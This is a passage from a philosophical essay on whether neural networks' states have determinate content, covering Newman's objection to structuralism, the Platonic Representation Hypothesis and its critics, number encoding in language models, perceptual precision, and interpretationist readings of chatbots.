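The philosophical difficulty is older than neural networks. In 1927, Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the unperceived physical world. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would amount to knowing almost nothing about it.

Newman explains sameness of structure with a map of who knows whom. The map has a dot for each person in a group and a line between two dots whenever those people are acquainted. The people and the dots have the same structure, although a line on paper is nothing like an acquaintance. In general, two collections have the same structure if we can pair their members so that a relation holds between members of one collection exactly when its counterpart holds between their partners in the other.

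However, any collection with the right number of members has any structure we like. We could pair each of ten houses in a street with one of Lässig's output units, and say that two houses are "related to degree 0.5" if their units have a similarity of 0.5. The houses would then have the same structure as the units. If the units represented whatever shares their structure, they would represent the houses as much as the digits.

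Newman thought it would be too weak a fix to exclude artificial relations, like this one between houses, by restricting the theory to real relations. He defined real relations as those with some property besides holding between the things they hold between. If we name four events a, α, β and γ, then "denoted by letters of different alphabets" is a real but trivial relation that connects the first event to each of the others and connects no other pair. We would have to restrict the theory to important relations, but someone who knows only which things a relation connects cannot tell whether it is important. Newman concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as the nearness of events in space and time.

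A structural theory of content can make a similar change by specifying the relation. If the relation is resemblance in shape, it is a substantive question whether the digits have the structure in Lässig's table, and the ten houses almost certainly don't. But the theory then needs a reason for choosing resemblance in shape over, say, how often people confuse two digits when reading quickly, and the weights don't provide one.

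Some philosophers think Newman's objection proves less than it seems to. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. If he meant only that some relations or other have a certain structure, we would know at most how many things there are. If he meant that we know how things are related but not which things they are, we would know a great deal. *Is Structure Not Enough?* also denies that Newman showed structural knowledge to be uninformative. These replies may rescue Russell, but they don't help a representationalist much. She needs to know what a state represents, and she can't know that if her theory leaves open which things have the structure.

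She could avoid this by saying that phenomenal character is structural. *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* (2026) describes a view on which what a shade of red is like depends on its relations to all other experiences. Nothing outside the subject would then have to occupy the structure. Newman's objection still applies, though, because a pattern of relations among experiences may be just as easy to find elsewhere. The paper proposes a solution from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness on which even a simple-seeming quality has its own internal structure. But then the quality would no longer depend on what the experience represents, so this solution does little to defend representationalism.

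*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) suggests requiring that later processes be able to use the structure, a restriction like the one Williams places on language models. This would exclude many accidental matches. It would probably exclude Lässig's table too, because the output units are the network's last layer and nothing after them compares their weights.

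### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Lässig found that networks were easier to decode when their units had more similar neighbours across training runs. Researchers had already reported this kind of agreement between much larger models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text.

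To compare a vision model with a language model, they used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others whose vectors were closest to it in the vision model. They did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many of the ten matched:

score = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of nearest neighbours in the two models, and k is 10. If three of the ten neighbours match for every picture, the score is 0.3. Choosing neighbours at random would give about 0.01. Better language models generally scored higher, but the best reached only 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that score was a strong result. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to one another.

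Their explanation is that pictures and text have a common source. In an idealised world, they proved, certain kinds of network would learn the same similarities from either one. Apart from a constant, the similarity between two items a and b would be

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This is high when a and b occur close together more often than by chance. In a real example, the researchers arranged colours by how often they occur together in photographs and, separately, by what language models had learned from text. Both arrangements roughly matched the way colours look to people.

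The proof assumes that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that no two events share either. Real pictures and descriptions don't meet this assumption. Huh and colleagues themselves doubt that words can fully convey the experience of watching a total solar eclipse.

Even if we grant the assumption that events, pictures and descriptions match one to one, it causes trouble for a theory of content. All three would have exactly the same patterns of co-occurrence, so the similarities that a network learns would fit each equally well. Two networks could converge completely without their shared structure determining whether they represented the events, the pixels or the words. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models trained on different kinds of data align but finds the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

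### Which kind of structure converges

Later work has cast doubt on how much the models share. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) looked for neighbours among 15 million pictures and captions instead of 1,024. The score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still about 12,000 times chance but means that the models agreed on less than one neighbour in a hundred. The nearest neighbour of a car in a small collection may be whatever other car is available, but in a large one a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

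Part of this fall comes from the method. The ten nearest neighbours among millions are much closer to a picture than the ten nearest among a thousand, so the larger test requires finer agreement. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, the score stays roughly stable. But a representationalist would need fine agreement to say that two models had the same experiences. The experience of Tye's red-17 differs from that of red-18, and a structure that only separates red things from green ones would not distinguish them.

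Another difficulty is that some similarity scores increase with model size even when the numbers inside the models are random. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, traced this to two causes. Longer vectors look more alike by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, recalculated the scores each time, and counted only similarity above a level that the shuffled scores rarely exceeded.

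Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of the scores was *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, which compares the two models' whole tables of similarities and is 1 if they match perfectly. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that better models increasingly match in which things they place close together, but not in how close those things are.

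*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that this comparison mixed up two differences between the measures. Nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on exact distances. The researchers therefore linked all the pictures into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, did the same for the captions, and counted the links that the two trees shared. This measure covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would explain.

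They then required the distances to agree too, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight:

weight = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If a link is 10% longer in one model, its weight is about 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01. With τ at 0.1, the nearest-neighbour score fell to 39.2% of its original value and the tree score to 34.9%. With τ at 0.01, they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. The advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more important because any strict test would lower the scores.

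An October paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* by Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), disputes parts of both conclusions. A tree of this kind always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and such links made up about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models. The tree score is therefore largely another measure of nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger's correction can itself produce the reported change, because it applies to the best-matching pair of layers, and the level expected by chance may grow faster than the score. In one family of only three language models, the correction turned a rising trend in CKA into a falling one. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction, so convergence on an overall structure remains possible.

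These disputes matter to a structural theory of experience because the theory has to say which relations count. Suppose that in one model the distance from red is 1 to orange and 2 to yellow, while in another it is 1 to orange and 10 to yellow. Orange is red's nearest neighbour in both. The two models could have the same experience of red if its character depends only on the order of the neighbours, but not if it depends on the distances. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) proposes another standard, the directions in which vectors move from one input to another. A measurement can show that models agree by one of these standards, but not that experience depends on that standard.

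### Agreement without learning

Two models might also be similar for reasons unrelated to what they learned. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. Average similarity, measured by CKA, was 0.612 between trained models but 0.864 between untrained versions with random weights. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also lower for trained models (0.435) than for untrained ones (0.592). Much of the similarity must come from the models' common design and the identical text they were given. On most theories of content, an untrained network represents little or nothing, so similarity alone is poor evidence that two networks share a content.

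The trained models were also more alike on problems that few of them solved (0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although the opposite was true for mathematics. They were much more alike in the layers before a correct answer became predictable (0.875) than in the layers after that point (0.274). If content depends partly on what a network later does with a state, two models could have similar early states with different content.

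This doesn't explain all the agreement that Huh and colleagues found. Vision and language models receive quite different inputs, so shared text can't explain their similarity. In Lässig's experiment, too, untrained networks scored no better than chance.

### Whether convergence removes any candidates

Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that no amount of alignment could solve the disjunction problem. If two models both respond to a horse in poor light as they respond to dogs, their alignment is higher than if only one did. But we can't tell from the score whether both misrepresented a horse or correctly represented "dog or horse in poor light". Similarly, two networks trained on the same photographs of wolves in snow might match perfectly, but the match would not show whether they represented snow or pale ground.

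Landau and Keren think that researchers need to find out what a state does for the system, which later parts use it, and what counts as success. They also suggest that Gröger's results show the disjunction problem in practice. This seems to confuse two problems. Gröger's correction removes similarities that arise by chance, but snow and pale ground do appear together in the photographs. Even with no chance similarity, it would still be unclear which of them a state represented.

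The best case for convergence is the reason Huh and colleagues give for expecting it, which is that fewer internal arrangements can support many tasks than can support one. A network that only has to separate wolves from huskies can treat all pale ground alike. If it also has to identify beaches and winter scenes, it needs states that respond differently to sand and snow. Candidates that fitted the first task equally well no longer fit all three. If many capable models with different designs turn out alike, this is some evidence that few arrangements would have worked. The comparison of 78 vision models supports this better than the comparisons of pictures with text, since the models differed in design and the more capable ones agreed more.

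Convergence would also count against candidate contents specific to one model, such as an accidental detail of its training pictures. But it wouldn't necessarily favour what people perceive, because the networks in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shared patterns that people can't see.

Additional tasks also can't separate candidates that go together in all of them. A thousand networks trained under a single colour of light, as Deep65 was, might agree perfectly, and both the surface and the light it reflects would still fit. Only a task or an example on which a candidate fails can rule it out. A single network trained on the same tasks would therefore lose the same candidates, even with no other model to compare it with.

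## Networks that encode numbers: how precise a represented magnitude is

Some candidate contents differ only in how precise they are. Suppose a state of a network represents the temperature of water in a tank. It might represent the temperature as exactly 37 °C, as between 36 and 38 °C, or just as lukewarm. Its content is imprecise if it determinately represents one of these ranges, and indeterminate if no fact favours one range over another.

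Language models are useful here because researchers can measure how finely their activations distinguish one number from the next, and how much of this detail later layers use.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. The best of them got 98.0% of the 10,000 possible sums right, and GPT-J, the one they examined most closely, got 80.5%. As the number increased, part of its activation vector changed steadily, while other parts repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They modelled the vector for a number a as

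h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

C is a matrix fitted to the activations, and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every T numbers. A circle combined with a steady rise makes a helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by turning these hands. For 27 + 35, the hand on the ten-number circle moves seven tenths of a turn and then another five tenths. It stops two tenths past a full turn, so the answer ends in 2. On the hundred-number circle, 27 hundredths of a turn plus 35 hundredths makes 62 hundredths.

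To check that GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers took an original sum, such as 27 + 35, and changed it to 50 + 35. They then replaced the activations for 50 with those for 27. At the most effective layer, this raised the model's score for the answer to the original sum by 8.34 on average. Inserting the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21, and the circles alone by 6.83, but a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by only 3.09. The helix captures most of what the model uses for addition. For dividing by 5, however, the helix raised the score by 4.55 and principal component analysis by 5.24, so the activations may also encode numbers in some other way.

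The circles differ in precision because neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the ten-number circle but only 3.6 degrees apart on the hundred-number one. Suppose noise prevents later layers from reading any angle more accurately than to within 18 degrees. The hundred-number circle then shows only that the number is between 22 and 32, and the ten-number circle shows only that it ends in 7. Only 27 fits both. So a state can have exact content even if the content of each of its parts is imprecise. The content of the ten-number circle fits 7, 17, 27 and so on, which don't form a range.

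How precise the activations seem also depends on how researchers read them. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes designed to detect circular structure accurately recovered a model's answers to three-digit problems from its deeper layers, while linear probes did poorly. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that wave-based probes worked well across six models, and notes that a probe's accuracy is a lower bound on the information in the activations.

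However, a model may not use the information that a probe can find in it. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) compared two types of model that turn a text into a single vector. Numbers were easier to decode from one type, but the other was better at finding the text with the right number.

### How fine is a temperature?

To represent the whole number 27 exactly, a state only has to distinguish it from 26 and 28, but temperature varies continuously. Suppose a network controls the heater in the water tank, and one unit's activation rises linearly from 1 to 2 as the water warms from 0 to 100 °C. Many networks store activations in *bfloat16*, a format that uses 16 binary digits for each number but only seven for the fraction. Between 1 and 2, this allows 2⁷ = 128 steps of about 0.0078, or 0.8 °C each. Water at 37 °C should give 1.37, but the nearest available value is about 1.367, which is also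 the nearest for any temperature from about 36.3 to 37.1 °C. In a 32-bit format, the steps would be about a hundred-thousandth of a degree.

Engineers often use *quantization*, which rounds a network's numbers more coarsely, to reduce the memory and computation it needs. Suppose they could round this activation to 16 levels without changing any output, but not to eight. Each level would cover about 6 °C, and 37 °C would fall in the band from 31.25 to 37.5 °C. The activation would distinguish temperatures to within a degree, but the network would not use such small differences.

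Tye's theory allows both the 0.8 °C grain and the 6 °C grain. Given a perfect thermometer, the unit has activation 1.367 if and only if the water is between 36.3 and 37.1 °C. But the unit is also in the less specific state of having an activation somewhere in a wider band, and that state covaries with a 6 °C range of temperatures. Tye can choose between the two grains by appealing to his requirement that the content of experience be poised to affect beliefs and desires. A difference that can't affect any output isn't poised, so the 6 °C grain would be the one that matters for experience.

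Millikan's theory also favours a coarse grain, because it ties content to what the heater control needs. The grain could be even coarser than 6 °C if several neighbouring heater settings would work equally well. On Neander's theory, the state can't represent exactly 37 °C, because water at 36.9 °C would have had the same effect. That suggests the 0.8 °C grain, but training may have given the unit the function of responding only to differences that affected the loss. Shea's theory also favours a coarser grain, because the finer correlation adds nothing to the explanation of how the network does its job.

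These answers assume a perfect thermometer. Suppose instead that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and that all temperatures are equally likely. When it reads 37 °C, the water is between 35 and 39 °C about 95% of the time and between 34 and 40 °C about 99.7% of the time. Dretske's definition of indication requires a probability of 1, which neither range reaches. He could say that background conditions fail when the error is large, but then he has to say how large it must be to count as a failure. Tye has to make the same decision about optimal conditions.

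In *Attention and the Indeterminacy of Visual Experience*, Stazicker (2011) argues that a visual state represents a property only if, in normal circumstances, the state would not have occurred without that property. When someone sees a 10 cm line from a distance, the state would also have occurred if the line had been very slightly longer, so it can't represent exactly 10 cm. It might represent a length between 9.995 and 10.005 cm, which is an imprecise but fully determinate content.

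Stazicker accepts that his condition may not settle whether the range is this one or 9.997 to 10.003 cm, because the probabilities fall off gradually. But he presents it as only one condition on representation, and something else might settle the exact range. None of the theories discussed so far supplies anything else for the thermometer, so its content is imprecise and also, within narrow limits, indeterminate.

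### Exact shades and uncounted speckles

Tye thinks human colour experience is as precise as it could be. Shades such as red-17 are *minimal*, which means they have no more specific shades within them.

He distinguishes this fineness of grain from *richness*, which means that an experience contains more information than its subject can extract. His evidence for richness is an experiment in which George Sperling showed people twelve letters for a twentieth of a second. They could name at most a third of them. But when a tone just after the letters vanished indicated one row of four, they could usually name at least three of its letters. Information about all the rows must still have been available.

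This suggests a way to test whether the tank network's finer distinctions are poised. If some instruction or change in the other inputs would make its output depend on a difference of 1 °C, the finer information is available in the same way as the unreported letters. Otherwise, it is more like the information in early vision that Tye excludes from experience. The second result would be hard to establish, because engineers would have to rule out every possible input.

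An experience can also be indefinite about a number. In a puzzle that Gilbert Ryle put to A. J. Ayer, someone glances at a speckled hen and sees that it has many speckles, but it doesn't look to her as if it has any particular number. In *How speckled is the hen?*, Nanay (2009) compares Tye's and Dretske's solutions. Suppose there are 27 speckles. Tye says that she sees the speckles but not each individual one, so she doesn't see the hen as having 27. Dretske says that she does see each one, but isn't aware of how many there are because that would require awareness of a further fact. Nanay thinks each is right about some cases. Tye's account fits a distant flock of geese that looks like a swarm of dots too small to follow individually. Dretske's fits a nearer flock, where you could attend to any goose you chose without knowing the total.

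A network that receives a picture of the hen might have a state for a speckled texture and none for single speckles, as in Tye's account, or a separate state for each speckle and none for their number, as in Dretske's. In both cases the pixels would contain enough information to count the speckles, but that wouldn't make "27" part of any state's content. Munton argues more generally, in *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, that vision often gets information about a general property without first getting more specific information. If so, indefinite content needn't be a degraded form of exact content.

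### Can experience be more definite than its content?

Block thinks that imprecise content is a serious problem for representationalists. His argument in *Attention and Mental Paint* (2010) starts from experiments by Marisa Carrasco and colleagues, in which people kept their eyes on a point between two striped patches. The left patch had a contrast of 22% between its light and dark stripes, and the right one 28%. When people attended to the left patch, its apparent contrast increased and the two patches looked equal.

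Block argues that neither way of seeing the left patch is an illusion. Attention varies gradually across the visual field, and a phone call can reduce it everywhere, so no particular amount of attention is the right one for seeing contrast. If both experiences are accurate but differ in content, they must represent ranges that include 22%. He suggests 16% to 28% without attention and 22% to 34% with it. But people can detect differences in contrast of about 2%, and he denies that there is any single way for something to look "22% plus or minus 6%", saying that the patch looks more definite than that. He concludes that the range may well be the content of the experience but can't determine the experience's character.

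A representationalist could say that one of the experiences is slightly wrong. Block replies in *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision* that perception can't be slightly wrong most of the time, because it has content only if it has a history of representing things accurately. Tye and Dretske would find this hard to dismiss, since their own theories tie content to what happens when the senses work properly.

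Stazicker instead denies that the experience is so definite. In a similar experiment he discusses, an attended gap 0.20 degrees wide looked the same as an unattended gap 0.23 degrees wide. If the smaller gap looks between 0.16 and 0.24 degrees wide without attention and between 0.19 and 0.27 with it, both experiences are accurate. Representing a range needn't feel like considering a list of alternatives. Someone can think that Pierre is in France without thinking that he is in Paris or Lyon or the Camargue. Similarly, an experience can present a single width without presenting an exact one.

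This answers Block's complaint that a range would have to look fuzzy or disjunctive. It is less clear that the ranges are so wide. Stazicker points out that people saw the gaps for only 40 milliseconds, too briefly for vision to resolve much detail. But Block says readers can see the effect of attention on contrast in a printed figure, which they can look at for as long as they like.

Attention may also have effects that ranges can't explain. Speaks (2010), in *Attention and Intentionalism*, gives an example similar to Chalmers's two points of light, a figure in which several vertical lines cross a horizontal one. The figure is so simple that a crossing doesn't plausibly gain any detail when someone attends to it. Speaks also objects to explanations like Chalmers's, on which the attended thing looks more salient. He argues that such a representation could never be wrong, since being salient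 in this sense is just being attended to. Jung (2026), in *Beyond Veridicality*, replies to Block by extending the notion of content to include how attention guides action. Two accurate experiences can then differ in content, but content is no longer just what would have to be the case for an experience to be accurate.

A version of Block's problem can arise in the tank network. Suppose an alarm raises the temperature unit's activation by 0.06. Water at 22 °C then produces an activation of 1.28, the same as water at 28 °C produces when the alarm is off. If the state is accurate in both cases, its content must be a range that includes both temperatures, even though the activation is far more precise. On Block's view, the network's experience could be as definite as the activation, while on Stazicker's it could present the temperature only as somewhere in that range.

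Engineers could find out whether the wide range is needed. Block suggests that human vision may keep track of where attention is and correct for its effects. If the network's later layers subtract 0.06 whenever the alarm is on, the activation and the alarm signal together can represent 22 °C. If they don't and the heater responds wrongly as a result, it is natural to say the state misrepresents the temperature. There is a good case for the wide range only if the heater works equally well either way.

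Even then, Block's argument would be hard to apply to the network. It relies on how definite the patch looks to people, which readers can judge by looking at his figure. Nobody can check in this way whether a temperature would seem definite to the network, so a representationalist can accept the wide range and say that the network's experience would be equally indefinite.

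## A chatbot under interpretation: whether content depends on the interpreter

The theories discussed so far start from a single state, such as the temperature unit in the tank network, and try to identify what it corresponds to in the world. People rarely understand one another this way. If a colleague picks up an umbrella on her way out, you assume that she expects rain and wants to stay dry, and you don't need to know anything about her neurons. *Interpretationism* bases a theory of content on this practice. On this view, a system has whatever contents the best overall interpretation of it assigns.

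Chatbots are an obvious test case for the theory that content comes from interpretation, since people already explain what a chatbot does by saying what it thinks and wants. The theory raises a new worry for representationalists, who hold that experience comes from content, because what a chatbot's experience is like might then depend on who interprets it.

### Making sense of Karl

In 1973, Donald Davidson asked what someone would have to know to interpret a speaker without prior knowledge of his language or beliefs. David Lewis replied a year later by asking how to work out what an imaginary man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the physical facts about him. As Chalmers explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Davidson's interpreter may use only Karl's behaviour, while Lewis's may also use what happens inside his head.

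Suppose Karl takes a bottle from the fridge and drinks from it. Perhaps he wants milk and believes the bottle contains it. But he would do the same if he wanted petrol and believed the bottle contained that. Both interpretations make his action rational, so interpreters also need the principle of *charity*, under which they attribute beliefs that fit a person's evidence and desires that make sense. Karl has just seen the label on the bottle, so the first interpretation is better.

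Daniel Dennett calls his version the *intentional stance*. An interpreter works out what a system ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. On this view, the system has beliefs and desires if such predictions are reliable. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the patterns an interpreter relies on predict behaviour unusually well for how simple they are, though not perfectly.

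Interpretationism doesn't require a believer to have any particular internal structure. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply the view to language models in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* and stress that it doesn't require consciousness either. They ask how a model could invent a new name for a new thing if its words have meaning only because people used them first. An interpretationist can answer that the model intends the name to refer to that thing, provided this hypothesis explains the model's behaviour well.

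### Agent, actor or predictor

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have used interpretationism to ask what ChatGPT wants. The answer depends on which of several interpretations fits best. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". She then asks it to play a pirate who is bad at geography, and it answers "Sydney".

If the chatbot is an agent, it believed all along that the capital is Canberra, and it said "Sydney" because it wanted to do as she asked. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) instead treats role-play as central to everything a chatbot does, which makes the helpful assistant as much a character as the pirate. Or the chatbot might just be a predictor of text, which believed first that "Canberra" was the likely next word and then that "Sydney" was.

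A model that has only been pre-trained is easiest to understand as a predictor. Asked for the capital of Australia, it may reply by asking for the capital of Austria, because such questions often come in lists. An agent who wanted to help wouldn't do that. After fine-tuning, a chatbot answers the question even if another question would be more probable in ordinary text. An interpreter could still treat it as predicting what a helpful assistant would write, but to work out what it will write, the interpreter has to work out what the assistant would believe and want. Adding a further desire to predict text explains nothing more, which is some reason to interpret the chatbot as an agent who wants to help.

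It is harder to decide whether to interpret the chatbot as an agent or an actor. Suppose that, when asked for Australia's capital, it answers "Canberra" with probability 0.9 and "Sydney" with probability 0.1. It might be an agent that is 90% confident that Canberra is the capital, or an actor with a 90% chance of playing someone who knows the answer and a 10% chance of playing someone who doesn't. Both interpretations predict about 900 "Canberra" answers in 1,000 conversations, but follow-up questions would help to distinguish them. If, in the other 100 conversations, the chatbot goes on to place Australia's parliament in Sydney, it seems to be playing a character with a false belief. If it corrects itself, "Sydney" was more like a slip.

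Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find its behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They also say there may be no determinate fact about how our concepts of belief and desire apply to such unfamiliar systems.

Some of the instability may come from looking for one set of beliefs in the whole model. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to a virtual entity bound to a single conversation and its memory. A commenter on pauldfr's blog similarly suggests assigning beliefs and desires to each conversation's agent. Two users who get conflicting answers would then be talking to two agents who disagree. This doesn't resolve the pirate case, though, because the pirate and the assistant appear in the same conversation.

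An interpreter can't assume that every desire a model represents is the model's own. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, describe a model continuing a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To write the ending, they point out, the model has to represent what David, Linda and the story's implied author believe and want.

Chalmers avoids some of these disputes by speaking of *quasi-beliefs*, which a system has if an interpreter could make sense of its behaviour by attributing the corresponding beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a 1960s program that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions, would then have a quasi-desire to know more about its users. He thinks ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree, and that philosophers will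 eventually have to say which systems have real beliefs. Representationalists have a particular reason to agree, since a quasi-belief that something hurts is presumably not enough for pain. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats talk with chatbots as make-believe. If that is right, a chatbot's statement "I'm in pain" may be no better evidence of what its states represent than a line in a play is of what the actor feels.

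### Rabbits, quus and permuted cities

These interpretations at least predict different behaviour in some situations. Three famous arguments in philosophy concern interpretations that no behaviour seems able to separate.

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist visiting people who say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might instead mean "undetached rabbit parts", since those are present whenever a rabbit is. Suppose the linguist points to an ear, then to a foot, and asks in the local language whether this is the same gavagai as that. The speaker says yes. An ear isn't the same part as a foot, so the answer favours "rabbit" if the linguist is right that a certain local word means "the same as". If that word means "belongs with", the speaker has correctly said that the two parts belong together.

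The same problem arises for a chatbot that learned English from text. It uses "rabbit", "same" and "two" much as people do, and Quine's alternative translations fit its usage and theirs equally well. Adding a camera would not help, because every picture of a rabbit is also a picture of undetached rabbit parts.

Saul Kripke's argument concerns arithmetic. Define a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than N

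x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose N is 57, and someone has only ever added smaller numbers. All her past answers fit both plus and quus. She is then asked for 68 + 57 and says 125. If she meant quus by "plus" before, she should have said 5, so Kripke asks what made 125 the right answer given what she meant.

She might reply that she was always disposed to say 125. But Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, points out that a person's dispositions are finite, so we can choose an N too large for her to compute with. A language model can have an exact limit. If it accepts at most a million digits of input, let N be 10 to the power of a million. Then no sum anyone could give the model would show whether it was adding or "quadding".

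Mistakes cause a further difficulty. The language model GPT-J got 8,050 out of 10,000 sums right. Its dispositions fit addition less well than they fit a strange function that matches addition for those 8,050 sums and gives GPT-J's own answers for the other 1,950. An interpreter who says that GPT-J adds but makes mistakes has to rely on something besides its dispositions to answer, and the same is true for a tired schoolchild who gets sums wrong.

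Hilary Putnam's argument is about reference. Imagine a world with only three cities in it, and swap round what the words refer to:

| Words | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | Cairo |
| "Cairo" | Cairo | Paris |
| "is in Africa" | applies only to Cairo | applies only to Paris |

"Cairo is in Africa" is true on both the usual interpretation and the permuted one, where "Cairo" refers to Paris and "is in Africa" applies to Paris. "Rome is in Africa" is false on both. In general, if p is the permutation, a name that referred to x now refers to p(x), and a predicate applies to p(x) exactly when it used to apply to x. Every sentence keeps its truth value, and Putnam showed how to extend the method so that this holds in every possible situation. An interpreter who tries only to make Karl's beliefs true therefore has no reason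 to prefer the usual interpretation.

One could require that "Paris" refer to whatever causes people to use the word. Putnam replied that we could reinterpret the word "causes" too. Lewis answered that reference must follow the actual causes, whatever the word "causes" means. He seems right, but his answer does less to settle what "Paris" refers to for a text-only chatbot than for someone who has been to Paris. Putnam's argument mostly doesn't apply to the toad's prey signal, because the signal doesn't have separate parts for a thing and a property.

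Translating "gavagai" as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit parts" never changes a sentence's truth value, since there can't be a rabbit without undetached rabbit parts, and Putnam's interpretations also preserve truth value. A representationalist who thinks that only accuracy conditions affect the character of experience can therefore ignore both arguments. But on Tye's later view, character consists of the qualities represented, so it matters which quality is attributed to which thing. Suppose someone sees a red tomato beside a cucumber. If we reinterpret her experience by swapping the two, as Putnam suggests, it attributes to the cucumber the property of being paired with a red tomato. It would be accurate in exactly the same situations, but it would no longer present a red tomato.

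Kripke's problem affects accuracy conditions too. The brickworks' state R might represent red, or it might represent "red if smaller than the Moon, and green otherwise". Every brick is smaller than the Moon, so both interpretations give the same result for every brick. The same alternative interpretation is available for human colour vision.

### An experience that depends on someone else

If several interpretations fit a system equally well, an interpretationist could let the interpreter's purposes decide between them. Suppose a chatbot writes that it is suffering. A user trying to keep the conversation going may do best to treat it as an agent in distress, while an engineer trying to reduce its training loss may do best to treat it as a predictor of text about distress. If each interpretation is correct for its purpose, representationalism implies that the chatbot suffers relative to the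 user but not relative to the engineer.

As with the toad and the biologist, this is hard to accept. Someone with toothache wouldn't believe that her pain depended on what her dentist was trying to explain. Robert Williams (not the Williams who wrote about structural correspondences) also objects that the view is circular, an objection Brian Ball discusses in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*. If Karl's beliefs depend on an interpreter's beliefs and projects, those must depend on another interpreter's, and so on. If two chatbots interpreted each other, what the first experiences would depend on what the second believes, which would depend on what the first believes.

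Most interpretationists reply that the "ideal interpreter" is a device for describing which contents fit the facts best, and that no actual interpreter is involved. Similarly, one can describe the shortest route between two towns by imagining a perfectly informed driver, but the route exists even if nobody drives it. Ball argues that the interpreter's own limits and tastes shouldn't matter. Our inability to see ultraviolet light is no reason to deny that bees see ultraviolet colours, and a correct interpretation of a lion should follow the lion's interests rather than ours. The only interest Ball leaves the interpreter is an interest in truth, which doesn't make content relative to anyone because every interpreter shares it.

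This answers the objection about the dentist, but it doesn't guarantee a single answer, because two routes can be equally short. If the ideal interpreter found two equally good interpretations of the chatbot, its experience wouldn't depend on anybody else, but it would still be indeterminate in the ordinary way.

For other purposes, it may be sensible to let content depend on the interpreter. Cappelen and Dever propose "interpreter-centric knowledge-maximization" for AI systems, which favours contents that help people gain knowledge from the systems. That suits a credit score, which is meant to inform a bank. Cappelen and Dever set consciousness aside, and their proposal would be a strange way to decide what a system feels.

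### Are some contents more natural?

Lewis had another way to reduce the number of interpretations. *Lewis on Intentionality* (Stalnaker 2004) attributes to him the view that the correct interpretation of someone's total theory is the admissible one that comes closest to making it true. To narrow down the admissible ones, Lewis ranked properties by how *natural* they are. The most natural are those that physics discovers, and the others are less natural the more complicated their definitions in physical terms. Philosophers call this *reference magnetism*, because natural properties are said to attract reference. The ranking favors plus over quus, since the definition of quus includes an extra condition, and it favors the usual meaning of "is in Africa" over the permuted one.

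The ranking has to trade off against fit, as GPT-J illustrates. Give each function one point for every sum on which it matches GPT-J's answer, and subtract k points for every exception in its definition. Addition scores 8,050 and the strange function scores

10,000 − 1,950k

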